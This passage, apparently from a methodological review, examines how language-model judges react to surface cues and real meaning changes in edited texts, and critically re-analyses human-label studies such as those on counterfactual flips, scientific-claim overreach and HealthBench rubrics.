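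The table gives the chance that a model puts two random items, one from each class, in the right order, averaged over the six models. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the model almost always gets the order wrong.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the cue, single answer | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Trained on the cue, equal-weight average | 0.700 | 0.913 |
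| Trained on balanced data, single answer | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| No added training, single answer | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| No added training, equal-weight average | 0.609 | 0.792 |

The researchers had deliberately taught the first group of models to use the cue, so its low scores show only that models learn to use a cue when doing so is rewarded in training. The 0.113 is more worrying because those models had not been trained on the remarks, yet they ranked correct solutions below incorrect ones almost nine times out of ten. They were acting as ordinary language-model judges and were misled by a user's opinion. Gender had much less influence on the untrained models, since averaging barely improved their occupation scores.

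Averaging can remove the influence of a cue only if someone knows about the cue and can list its values. It also doesn't help a judge that misses real changes. After averaging, the untrained models still ranked the solutions only slightly better than chance, presumably because they often couldn't tell whether the math was correct.

### Seven judges and slightly stronger claims

Chen and colleagues measured how often language-model judges miss real changes in meaning. The judges graded whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers then edited the claims to overreach, either by covering more cases (a scope edit) or by making a stronger claim about the same cases (a strength edit). After human annotators confirmed what the edits did, 246 of these edits remained, along with 96 that changed only formatting, tone or clause order.

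The table shows how often the judges changed their verdict on each kind of edit, averaged over seven judges. The examples are invented.

| Edit | Kind | Example | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | scope | "some samples" becomes "all samples" | 0.445 |
| Extend to another domain | scope | "in lakes" becomes "in lakes and rivers" | 0.445 |
| Remove a condition | strength | "at low temperatures" disappears | 0.379 |
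| Turn one observation into a rule | scope | "output rose" becomes "output rises" | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | scope | "older adults" becomes "adults" | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | strength | "improves" becomes "substantially improves" | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | strength | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 0.210 |

The judges missed more than half of every kind of change and almost four in five removed hedges. They rarely reacted to the harmless edits, changing their verdict on 2.9% of formatting changes, 5.3% of changes in tone and 8.4% of reordered clauses. The individual judges differed widely:

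| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R*, scope | *R*, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
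| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| **Average** | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Some of these verdict changes are probably noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an unchanged sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero. Most of those differences were too small to change the verdict, since the model changed only 8.3% of its verdicts on harmless edits. If noise changed the same share of its verdicts on real edits, the model responded to the meaning of about 48% of them instead of 56%. The same calculation gives about 15% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 7% for Llama 4 Scout.

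The study shows that judges miss real changes but leaves open how often they follow wrong cues. The judges overlooked "may", a word that carried part of the meaning. This isn't evidence that they follow keywords, because "may" is itself a keyword, and a program that counted hedges would detect every removal. The high *S* also doesn't show that the judges resist misleading words, because none of the harmless edits inserted words typical of the other verdict.

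All seven judges had a higher *R* for scope edits than for strength edits, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003. The average difference was 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. The model that checked the edits during their construction showed a similar gap, labeling 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits as claiming more than the original sentence. This evidence is weaker because nobody had confirmed the direction of those edits by hand.

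The reason for the gap is less clear. Before collecting results, Chen and colleagues predicted that judges would miss strength edits because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves nothing visible in the text. But judges detected deleted conditions more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit, and they detected the addition of "substantially", which is visible, only 23.5% of the time. A grouping the researchers tried afterwards, which separates explicit statements of scope from words of modality and degree, explains 50% of the variation between kinds of edit, compared with 40% for the original grouping.

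The paper's abstract also states as a result that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, which would explain why asking a model for accuracy can make its summaries overgeneralise more. The body of the paper presents this as a prediction that nobody had measured. The researchers also planned to test whether polling several judges, or asking one judge several times, would raise *S* without raising *R*, but they hadn't run that experiment.

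A judge with these weaknesses can still agree well with published labels, because cues predict many of those labels. The designers of RewardBench tried to prevent judges from succeeding by preferring long answers, but Chen and colleagues found that this only reversed the cue. The better answer is the longer one in 40.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is right in 59.7%. On MT-Bench, a classifier that sees only surface features matches 67.4% of human votes. The researchers can't tell whether the human voters were following length.

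### Reversing the response or the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when the evidence is reversed. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote rubrics, the criteria that a good response should meet. For each of 500 conversations they chose one criterion, and a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response separately. The 493 usable pairs gave these results:

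| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both as intended | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both the wrong way round | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" both times | 112 | 22.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each response would put about 25% of the pairs in each row, so Qwen did only slightly better than chance, labelling about 60% of individual responses as intended. It gave the two responses different verdicts in 55.6% of pairs, which would be its *R*, but in almost a third of those pairs the verdicts were the wrong way round.

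Some of the failures may come from faulty pairs, since Mistral-7B is a small model and might fail to satisfy a clinician's criterion, or satisfy it by accident when trying to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how many were faulty. Suppose faulty pairs explain the whole result, so that Qwen judges every sound pair correctly, and its verdicts on faulty pairs are as likely to differ in one direction as in the other. Faulty pairs would then account for all the wrong-way verdicts (17.8% of pairs) and an equal number of the right-way verdicts (37.7%). Only 37.7 − 17.8 = 19.9% of pairs would be sound, and about four in five would be faulty. That many would be hard to miss in a manual check, so Qwen likely caused many of the failures itself.

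The researchers ran all the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their answers partly random and may have worsened Qwen's results. They didn't report how often Qwen changed its verdict on an unchanged response. A 7-billion-parameter judge from 2024 is also a weak representative of language-model judges in general.

A second experiment kept each response the same and used Mistral-7B to reverse the criterion. Qwen reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In nearly all the failures, Qwen answered "violated" to both the original and the reversed criterion, which happened for 82.4% of the Gemma responses and 64.7% of the Llama responses.

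These figures are harder to interpret because a response can violate both a criterion and its reversal. If one criterion is "advises the patient to stop the drug" and the reversed one is "advises the patient to keep taking the drug", a response that never mentions the drug violates both. Qwen answered "violated" for only about half the responses in the first experiment, so it had no general bias toward that answer. Many of the repeated verdicts in the second experiment may therefore have been correct, which makes the second experiment much weaker evidence of missed changes than the first.

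Bagaria and colleagues also looked for cues in the rubrics, with a method much like that of the hypothesis-only models. They trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two verdicts, where guessing gives 50%) was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that Qwen judged violated.

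This could mean that the wording of a criterion influences the judge, or that some criteria are harder to meet and the classifier learned to recognise them. Responses will fail a criterion that demands a specific drug and dose more often than one that demands general advice, even if the judge reads every response perfectly. Separating the two explanations would require rewording the criteria without changing what they require and checking whether the verdicts change.

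### Stronger judges

Most of the judges in these experiments are small models or the cheaper versions in their makers' ranges, and stronger models may do better. The best of Chen and colleagues' judges had six times the *R* of the worst, which is a reason to expect large differences between models, though even the best missed 44% of the real changes.

*Judging by the Cover* contains a little evidence that negation and hedging mislead a stronger model, GPT-5.4, less than they mislead the classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to screen the answer pairs with reversed cues. It confirmed the intended labels, with high confidence, for 161 of the 179 pairs that had passed a mechanical check of their style. A model misled as badly as the classifiers would have rejected far more. The 18 rejected pairs may have been faulty, since the generator sometimes wrote "false"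 answers that were actually true.

However, the prompt made the task easier. The model had to say whether answer A was true and whether answer B was false, and A was always the one meant to be true. A model that tends to answer yes would have confirmed the labels without judging the answers. A fairer test would shuffle the answers and have the model pick the true one.

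## Whether human readers follow keywords more than models do

Researchers usually check edited texts, and the models that judge them, against human labels. This makes sense only if people follow meaning at least as well as the models do. In an appendix to *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords may mislead human readers, while language models weigh the deeper meaning. Their data don't support such a general claim, because readers counted more flips than the models on two tasks and fewer on the third, and nobody established which edits had changed the correct label. Other experiments show that people miss wrong words and are swayed by style, but this doesn't prove that they follow meaning less well than models do.

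### Ninety readers and fifteen judges

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which model to trust when checking whether an edit has flipped a label. They used FIZLE and FLARE to edit items from AG News, SST-2 and SNLI. Their abstract counts four generators, but the results cover five: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion. Fifteen models served as judges, seven for each generator, and the researchers sorted them by their relation to the generator:

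- **Same model:** the generator judges its own edits.
- **Same family:** the judge is a larger or smaller model from the same series.
- **Distilled:** the judge is a Qwen or Llama model that the company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1.
- **Independent:** the judge has no connection to the generator. BERT and RoBERTa had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the data set in question, while Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large worked from a prompt alone.

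All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Ninety native English speakers, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, labelled 45 edited texts for each combination of task, method and generator. For each combination, Wang and colleagues then identified the judges whose flip rates were closest to and furthest from the readers'. Independent judges without fine-tuning were closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest, while for BERT and RoBERTa the ratio was 0.54. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend an independent judge that hasn't been trained on the data set. But even the best judges differed from the readers by 22.78 percentage points on average, and the researchers conclude that people may still have to check the edits.

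The table shows the flip rates, in per cent, for the samples that the readers labelled, with the lowest and highest rates among the seven judges.

| Method and generator | AG News: people | AG News: judges | SST-2: people | SST-2: judges | SNLI: people | SNLI: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, Qwen 7B | 80 | 31–67 | 62 | 84–93 | 100 | 60–80 |
| FIZLE, Qwen 14B | 84 | 27–71 | 58 | 87–98 | 100 | 58–91 |
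| FIZLE, Qwen 32B | 62 | 31–71 | 67 | 84–91 | 100 | 58–84 |
| FIZLE, Llama 8B | 76 | 38–60 | 47 | 62–74 | 100 | 62–82 |
| FIZLE, Llama 70B | 64 | 43–66 | 42 | 74–86 | 100 | 63–87 |
| FLARE, Qwen 7B | 78 | 24–53 | 53 | 69–80 | 100 | 50–71 |
| FLARE, Qwen 14B | 73 | 16–38 | 67 | 79–93 | 100 | 53–71 |
| FLARE, Qwen 32B | 71 | 13–38 | 51 | 78–91 | 100 | 42–64 |
| FLARE, Llama 8B | 87 | 16–42 | 73 | 71–82 | 100 | 56–80 |
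| FLARE, Llama 70B | 73 | 36–58 | 62 | 76–91 | 100 | 47–76 |

Some of the judges' rates, such as 60.2%, are impossible with 45 texts, so they probably come from larger samples.

Each task has 70 comparisons between the readers and a judge. The readers counted more flips in 65 of them on AG News and in all 70 on SNLI, but fewer in 67 on SST-2. Subtracting the judges' average from the readers' gives differences of +31 points on AG News, −25 on SST-2 and +32 on SNLI. (The differences printed in the paper's main table are also human minus model, although its text describes them the other way round.)

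In these figures, the ranking of judges also depends heavily on the task. For news, BERT or RoBERTa was furthest from the readers in nine of the ten combinations. For film reviews, one of the two was closest, or tied for closest, in five of the ten.

A judge can also match the readers' flip rate and still be a poor substitute for them, because the two may disagree about individual texts. On the film reviews that Llama3-8B edited with FLARE, both the readers and RoBERTa counted 33 flips out of 45. Each left 12 texts with the old label. If those were different texts, the readers and RoBERTa disagreed on 24 of the 45.

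### The argument from SNLI

The suggestion that keywords mislead people more than models rests mainly on the SNLI results. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Readers gave every edited SNLI pair a label different from the original one.
2. The models changed the label less often.
3. Many of the edits inserted words typical of another label without making that label correct.
4. The readers therefore followed the inserted words.
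5. The models changed fewer labels because they used their knowledge to resolve the conflict between those words and the rest of the text.

Wang and colleagues don't state the third premise, but their argument depends on it, because readers who report a flip are misled only if there was no flip. They conclude cautiously that "humans may overfit to superficial cues".

The SNLI edits may well have been real flips. In the paper's printed example, the premise describes a church choir singing joyous songs. The edit changes the hypothesis from "The church has cracks in the ceiling", which is neutral, to "The church is completely empty and silent", which contradicts the premise. Anyone who reports a flip here has understood both sentences. The edit also replaces almost the whole hypothesis, which may be typical. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*,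 found that language models write fluent counterfactuals but struggle to keep the changes small. A large rewrite of one sentence has a good chance of changing how it relates to the other.

If all the edits were real flips, the readers made no mistakes and the models missed about a third of the flips, which would reverse the conclusion.

Some of the edits probably failed, though, because inference pairs are hard to flip and generators sometimes only replace a word with a synonym. But a perfect score would be strange even if every edit had worked, because it means that the readers never chose the original label for any of the 450 edited pairs. If they had chosen it by mistake 2% of the time, independently for each pair, the chance of a perfect score would have been 0.98⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. By comparison, all five labellers agreed on only 58% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

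Wang and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.55 among their readers, so the readers often disagreed. With that much disagreement, at least a few should have chosen the old label, yet the reported flip rate is 100%. Both figures could be correct, because two readers can disagree about whether an edited pair is neutral or a contradiction while both rejecting entailment, the old label. A data-processing error could also produce 100%. For instance, a case-sensitive program that compares "Neutral" with "neutral" will count every text as a flip. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the flip rate needs an explanation before it can support a theory of how people read.

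### What a low flip rate says about a model

The argument's last step treats the models' lower flip rates as a sign of deeper reading. The table below shows flip rates averaged over all ten combinations of method and generator, with the prompted judges separate from BERT and RoBERTa. It also includes the rate expected from random answers.

| Task | People | Prompted judges | BERT and RoBERTa | Random answers |
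|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.9 | 49.9 | 29.6 | 75.0 |
| SST-2 | 58.2 | 84.4 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| SNLI | 100.0 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 |

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model follows meaning. The two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, counted slightly fewer SNLI flips than the large prompted models did, and by far the fewest on AG News. But BERT did little better than guessing on HANS, where word overlap points to the wrong label. It probably counted few flips because the edited texts still contained many cues for the old label. A judge that follows those cues will keep its verdict, as will a judge that follows meaning when the edit hasn't changed the meaning.

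Some of the prompted judges were also poor at the task itself. On unedited SNLI pairs, Llama3-8B had an F1 score of 50.9 and Llama3-70B had 62.7, where guessing gives about 33. When these models failed to report a flip, they may simply have misclassified the pair, as they often did with unedited pairs.

Wang and colleagues' example, an altered report on Randy Johnson's pitching, doesn't show this difference either, because the inserted words swayed the model. They don't report how readers labelled the text. They say that readers might recognise Johnson and discount the business terms, or might be misled by "stock market" if they don't know who he is. This explanation fits either label, so no result could count against it.

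Keywords work differently in news classification than in inference. The phrase "stock market" is a cue for business wherever it appears, even when inserted into a sports report. But no single word makes a pair of sentences a contradiction, because the label depends on both sentences. "Not" is a cue for contradiction in the SNLI data, but crowd workers who have never seen the training data have no obvious reason to have learned that association.

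### Film reviews point the other way

On SST-2, the models reported a flip in 83% of the edited film reviews and the readers in 58%. The same reasoning would imply that here the models, rather than the readers, follow inserted keywords, while the readers weigh the deeper meaning. The gap was widest for Llama3-70B's FIZLE edits, where the readers counted 42% as flips and every judge counted at least 74%.

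This reading could be right, since a model could easily label a half-edit like the one of the invented film review as a flip when a person would not. But replacing an opinion word often does flip a review, so the models may have been right, and the readers may have missed flips through carelessness. The flip rates can't show which explanation is correct for either film reviews or inference pairs.

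Readers may have answered carelessly. A reader who picked labels at random would report flips in 75% of news items, because three of the four labels differ from the original, and in 50% of film reviews. The readers averaged 74.9% and 58.2%. The kappa of 0.55 is evidence against widespread random answering, which would give a kappa near zero. But the readers' flip rates on these two tasks are not, by themselves, evidence that they followed keywords or anything else in the texts.

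A further experiment in the same study raises similar doubts. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 ordinary items from each data set together with FIZLE edits, using each judge in turn to label the edits. They then compared BERT's answers on the readers' sample of edited texts with the readers' labels:

| Task | Match with readers' labels on edited texts | Accuracy on ordinary items | Guessing |
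|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 24–30% | 77–88% | 25% |
| SST-2 | 52–60% | 78–88% | 50% |
| SNLI | 22–44% | 52–66% | 33% |

On news, BERT matched the readers slightly more often (30.7%) when it had been trained without edited texts. So a classifier that labels most ordinary news items correctly agreed with the readers on edited ones hardly more often than chance. BERT may have kept predicting the old labels, the readers may have answered carelessly, or many edited texts may have had no clear label. Any of these would make the readers' labels a weak basis for judging whether readers or models follow keywords more.

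### Readers as both the standard and the ones misled

In its main text, *Truth or Twist?* ranks the judges against the readers' labels, but according to its appendix, keywords may have misled those readers. If so, a judge whose flip rate is close to theirs has probably made the same mistakes, and the recommended judges may be the worst ones. On SNLI, the readers' flip rate was 100%, so the judge "closest to people" is the one that reported the most flips.

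Both views could be partly right, because human labels might be the best standard available overall and still be unreliable for certain kinds of edit. But the ranking pools all three tasks, including the one in which, according to the appendix, the readers were misled.

Wang and colleagues also defend the ranking by arguing that judges closer to the readers provide better training labels. The results for news don't fit this well. BERT's average accuracy on ordinary news items was highest when RoBERTa had labelled the edits (86.6%) and next highest when the BERT judge had (85.1%), although these two judges had the flip rates furthest from the readers'. With labels from Phi4 and Mistral-Large, it reached 84.7% and 83.5%. The researchers suggest that judges have an advantage when their design is the same as the trained classifier's or similar to it. If so, success in training is not independent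 evidence that the readers were right.

### A better case from the news items

The AG News results are stronger evidence than the SNLI results that people follow keywords. Generators often insert a few words from the new topic without changing the event, and they probably did this in many of the AG News edits. Readers still reported flips in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for the prompted models.

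Suppose that only half of the news edits truly changed the correct label. The readers would then have reported flips in 75% of cases only if they accepted at least half of the failed edits, even if they caught every real flip:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *S*) = 0.75, so *S* = 0.5

The prompted models, at 50%, could have labelled every text correctly. On these assumptions, the readers followed keywords, but the models may not have. In the iFlip study, people gave FIZLE's news edits low ratings, which is slight evidence that many of the edits were weak.

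But the result depends on how many of the edits are assumed to have really flipped the label. If 75% did, the readers could have been right every time, and the models would have missed a third of the flips. Even if half did, the models could have reached 50% by missing half of the real flips and accepting half of the failed edits.

The difference between the two editing methods may be a better clue. The prompted judges counted 62% of FIZLE's news edits as flips but only 38% of FLARE's, and BERT and RoBERTa also counted fewer of FLARE's. The readers' rate hardly changed, at 73% for FIZLE and 76% for FLARE. If FLARE's edits were less successful, the readers didn't notice. They may have counted any mention of the new topic as a flip, or they may not have read closely. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same readers paraphrases and cue insertions of about the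 same size, as in the three-part test of the two invented judges. Readers who follow keywords would change their labels mainly on the cue insertions, while careless readers would change them on both.

### Overlooking a wrong word

The best-known example of shallow reading is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the man in the story was Noah. The illusion depends on the similarity between Moses and Noah, who are both Old Testament figures with stories about water. People aren't fooled when the question names someone as out of place as Richard Nixon.

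In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) argue more broadly that people often form only a rough interpretation of a sentence, good enough for the task at hand, instead of working out its full structure. In experiments Ferreira published in 2003, listeners had to name who did what in short sentences. They made more mistakes with passive sentences than with active ones, especially when the event was implausible, as in "The dog was bitten by the man". A listener who makes this mistake relies on what dogs and men usually do, much as a word-counting model would have to.

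These experiments show that people can miss what a sentence says, but not that they follow inserted keywords. Someone who answers "two" has overlooked a word that should have changed the answer, which in a judge would be a failure of sensitivity (*R*), not of invariance (*S*). Someone who reads a baseball report just as inattentively will probably overlook "deals" and "quarters" and call it sports, which happens to be the sensible label.

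The illusion is therefore more like a judge missing a removed "may" than a judge being misled by "dividend". It would matter most for subtle true flips, where one new word changes the label but the rest of the text still fits the old one.

### Style and human preferences

There is more direct evidence that surface features affect how people rate text quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. An assertive tone is a cue in the strict sense, because confident writers are often right but confidence doesn't make a statement true.

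Human votes on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, may show a similar effect. Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictor, which used features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges, matched 67.4% of these votes across 2,575 pairs of answers. The figure for RewardBench, whose labels come from how its pairs were built, was 62.4%. The researchers had expected the human votes to be harder to predict from such features than the RewardBench labels.

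Chen and colleagues suggest that their theory of which labels can be predicted from surface features may be incomplete, or that people's preferences on this task may largely be preferences for length.

Very different kinds of voters could produce the 67.4% figure. Suppose voters decided 35% of the pairs by surface features alone and their other votes were unrelated to those features. The predictor would then be right 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 67.5% of the time. But voters who cared only about quality would produce the same figure if the better answer also had the right surface features in about two-thirds of the pairs. That is plausible, because a longer answer to a difficult question often contains more of what the questioner needs. In a controlled test, researchers would lengthen an answer without adding information and check whether people then preferred it.

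Human ratings aren't always this predictable. Chen and colleagues also tested HelpSteer2, in which people rated single answers. Surface features predicted those ratings with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.07, the lowest of the five public data sets. The figure was 0.30 for MT-Bench answers considered one at a time. Both sets contain human judgments, so the difference must come from the task, the answers or the raters, not from a fixed human tendency to follow surface features.

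### People and GPT-4 rate the same sentiment flips

In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on the same edited WhatsApp messages, which came from health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. The messages mix English, Swahili and the urban slang Sheng, and their tone often depends on an emoji or a shared joke. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each message with the sentiment reversed and then chose the best one. Some edits were tiny, such as changing *Napenda wazo lako* ("I like your idea") to *Sipendi wazo lako* ("I dislike your idea"), while others required rewriting the whole message.

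Six people and two versions of GPT-4 evaluated a sample of 50 flips by answering yes or no on four criteria. The table gives the average scores, where 1 means every answer was yes.

| Criterion | People | GPT-4 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Natural | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment clearly flipped | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaning preserved | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The paper describes the human raters as stricter, especially about naturalness and preserving meaning. Its table contradicts this on meaning, where people accepted 78% of the flips and the models only 58%. The two groups may have understood the criterion differently. Reversing someone's opinion changes the meaning of the message by definition, so a judge who took the question literally could answer no almost every time, while a person might take it to be whether the message is still about the same thing. Even so, the scores don't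 support the paper's suggestion that the models were less sensitive to changes in meaning.

People were harder than the models to convince that the sentiment had flipped, as were the readers of edited film reviews. This is the clearest agreement between the two studies, and it goes against the idea that people are quicker than models to accept inserted words as a change of label. Ochieng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often made negative versions too harsh, and that people marked these down while the models often gave them high scores. A strongly worded complaint contains plenty of negative words, but it may not be something a young person in the group would write.

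The comparison isn't fair, though, because GPT-4 was rating texts it had written and selected, and may have favoured them. The sample is also small, so the gap in the flip scores corresponds to about ten messages.

The human ratings also cast some doubt on the study's sentiment classification results. When the researchers tested classifiers on the flipped messages, the two GPT-4 versions scored 0.98 on a measure that combines F1 with the share of messages a model managed to label. The correct labels were the targets GPT-4 had been given when generating the flips. If about a fifth of the flips weren't clear to people, part of that score may reflect GPT-4's ability to recover those targets rather than how a reader in Nairobi would understand the messages.

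### Careful readers and small words

Chen and colleagues' human annotators were much better than the models at noticing small changes. To confirm the edits to scientific claims, three annotators compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. The table shows their majority verdicts alongside the average results of the seven language-model judges on the edits the annotators confirmed.

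| Edit | Annotators saw the intended change | Judges changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hedge | 48 of 58 (83%) | 21% |
| Add an intensifier | 49 of 51 (96%) | 24% |
| All seven kinds of stronger claim | 246 of 288 (85%) | 32% |

The annotators may have done better than 85%, because some of the edits they rejected had probably failed to strengthen the claim. Changes to formatting, tone and clause order also rarely distracted them, and the majority said that 96 of 98 such edits left the strength of the claim unchanged. The researchers excluded two other kinds of edit that added words but were meant to be harmless, because the annotators disagreed about them too often.

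But the annotators had an easier task than the judges. They saw the two sentences side by side, which makes a missing "may" easy to spot, while the judges graded each sentence separately. Taking the majority vote of three annotators also removes many individual mistakes. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. A fair comparison would have both people and stronger models grade single sentences, and it might show that people overlook a missing "may" about as often as they overlook the wrong name in the Moses illusion.

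## What makes a human check of a label valid

Researchers usually defend human labels by reporting how often the readers agreed. Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. It doesn't measure construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the property researchers want to measure. Readers can agree on every label and still produce invalid labels if they all answer the wrong question in the same way.

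Agreement between two people supports a label only if they were asked what the text is about. In the altered report, the pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out 14 "deals". Two people asked what the report is about may both answer "sports", while two others asked which label a computer would choose may both answer "business". Both pairs agree perfectly, but the second pair's answers are predictions about the computer and not evidence of the correct label.

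Agreement between two readers sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they give a text different labels, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share *A* of the texts, their average accuracy therefore can't exceed *A* + (1 − *A*)/2, or (1 + *A*)/2. Readers who agree on 80% of texts are right at most 90% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit, because two readers can agree on the wrong label every time.

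### A question about the text or about a model

In the reader study in *Truth or Twist?*, people counted more flips than the models on two tasks and fewer on the third. The study is a good case to examine because Wang and colleagues published their instructions. They told participants that the study was about how people simulate a model's behaviour, and asked them to choose a label "based solely on the explanations", which meant the edited texts.

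This wording comes from research on explaining models. In a simulatability test, people see an explanation of a model's behaviour and try to predict the model's answer. Accurate predictions are evidence that the explanation is good. A participant who expects a program to answer "business" because the text contains "stock market" has done that task well. When the task is to check the correct label, though, answering "business" for the baseball report would probably be a mistake.

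Elsewhere in the instructions, Wang and colleagues correctly asked readers for the topic of each article and the sentiment of each review, and they defined the three inference labels accurately. A reader who skimmed the introduction would have labelled the texts as intended, but the published labels don't show which readers skimmed it.

This matters for the claim that keywords mislead people. Suppose half the news edits really changed the topic and the other half only inserted business or sports terms. Suppose also that half the readers labelled the texts correctly, while the other half predicted what a keyword-led program would answer. The first group would flip their labels on half the edits and the second group on all of them, so the overall flip rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 75%. Wang and colleagues found the same rate for news, so their result could have arisen without keywords misleading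 anyone.

Readers also had to choose exactly one label. They could mention other suitable labels in an optional follow-up question, but the flip rates count only the main choice. They had no option for a text that fit none of the labels, so a reader who found the baseball report absurd still had to choose a topic.

The study was right to show readers each edited text by itself, without the generator's name, so that they couldn't spot the new words and infer which label the editor wanted.

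### Ties and missing readings

At least two people read each text, and when no label had a majority, Wang and colleagues chose one themselves. With two readers, every disagreement is a tie. We can estimate how often readers tied from the reported kappa of 0.55, since raw agreement is *p*ₒ = κ + (1 − κ)*p*ₑ, where *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The table assumes that the same kappa applies to every task, that each text had two readers, and that they used all the labels equally often.

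| Task | Labels | Chance agreement | Raw agreement | Ties in 45 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | about 10 |
| SNLI | 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | about 14 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | about 15 |

On these assumptions, the researchers themselves decided a fifth to a third of the "human" labels. For film reviews, a tie is always between the old label and the new one, so their choices alone could move a flip rate by up to 22 percentage points. They don't say whether they knew the target label when they broke the ties.

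The ties may also help explain why the flip rate for inference pairs was exactly 100%. If each reader independently picked the old label for 5% of the 450 edited pairs, both would pick it for only about one pair in 400, and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that they never both picked it for the same pair. About 43 pairs would be ties between the old label and a new one. If the researchers resolved all of those in favour of the new label, the flip rate would be 100% even though one reader had chosen the old label in each tie. Nothing in the paper shows that they did this, but publishing the individual votes would settle the question.

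The number of readings is also unclear. Two editing methods, five generators and three tasks make 30 combinations. With 45 texts per combination and two readers per text, the study needed 2,700 readings (30 × 45 × 2), but 90 people reading 15 texts each supply only 1,350. That is exactly enough for one editing method, so the description may cover only half the study. Or each person may have filled in two questionnaires, which would fit the average time of 45 minutes, a long time for 15 short texts. Having one reader per text can't explain the shortfall, because kappa is calculated from pairs of labels.

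### How much 45 texts can show

Even perfect labels for 45 texts give only a rough estimate of a flip rate, because another 45 texts would have given a different one. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share *p* of *n* texts, it runs between

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If readers count 28 flips in 45 texts, the rate is 62%, with an interval from 48% to 75%. Even if they count flips in all 45, the interval extends down to 92%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 13.

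This uncertainty affects the ranking of judges by how close their flip rates came to the readers'. For the news items that Llama3-70B edited with FIZLE, the readers counted 29 flips, or 64.4%. The closest judge was Phi4-14B at 63.6%, which counted in favour of independent judges. With one flip fewer, the closest would have been Llama3-70B itself (62.6%), and with one more, the smaller Llama3-8B (66.2%). The kind of judge that came closest therefore depended on a single label, perhaps one that the researchers chose to settle a tie.

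To estimate a rate to within *d*, we need about *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² texts. When *p* = 0.5, the worst case, that is about 96 texts for a margin of ten percentage points and 384 for five.

Combining the ten sets of edits for each task gives 450 texts, all based on the same 45 originals. An original that is hard to flip is likely to be hard for every generator, so its ten edits partly repeat one another. With *m* edits of each original and a correlation ρ between their results, *N* texts give about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.2, the 450 texts are equivalent to about 161 independent texts.

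### Three readers who don't know which text is edited

Chen and colleagues' check of scientific claims was much stricter. Models from one family wrote the edits, a model from a second family screened them, and the judges came from other families. This separation matters because a model that decided which edits had strengthened a claim, and then served as the judge, would never be tested on changes it couldn't detect. It would already have screened those edits out.

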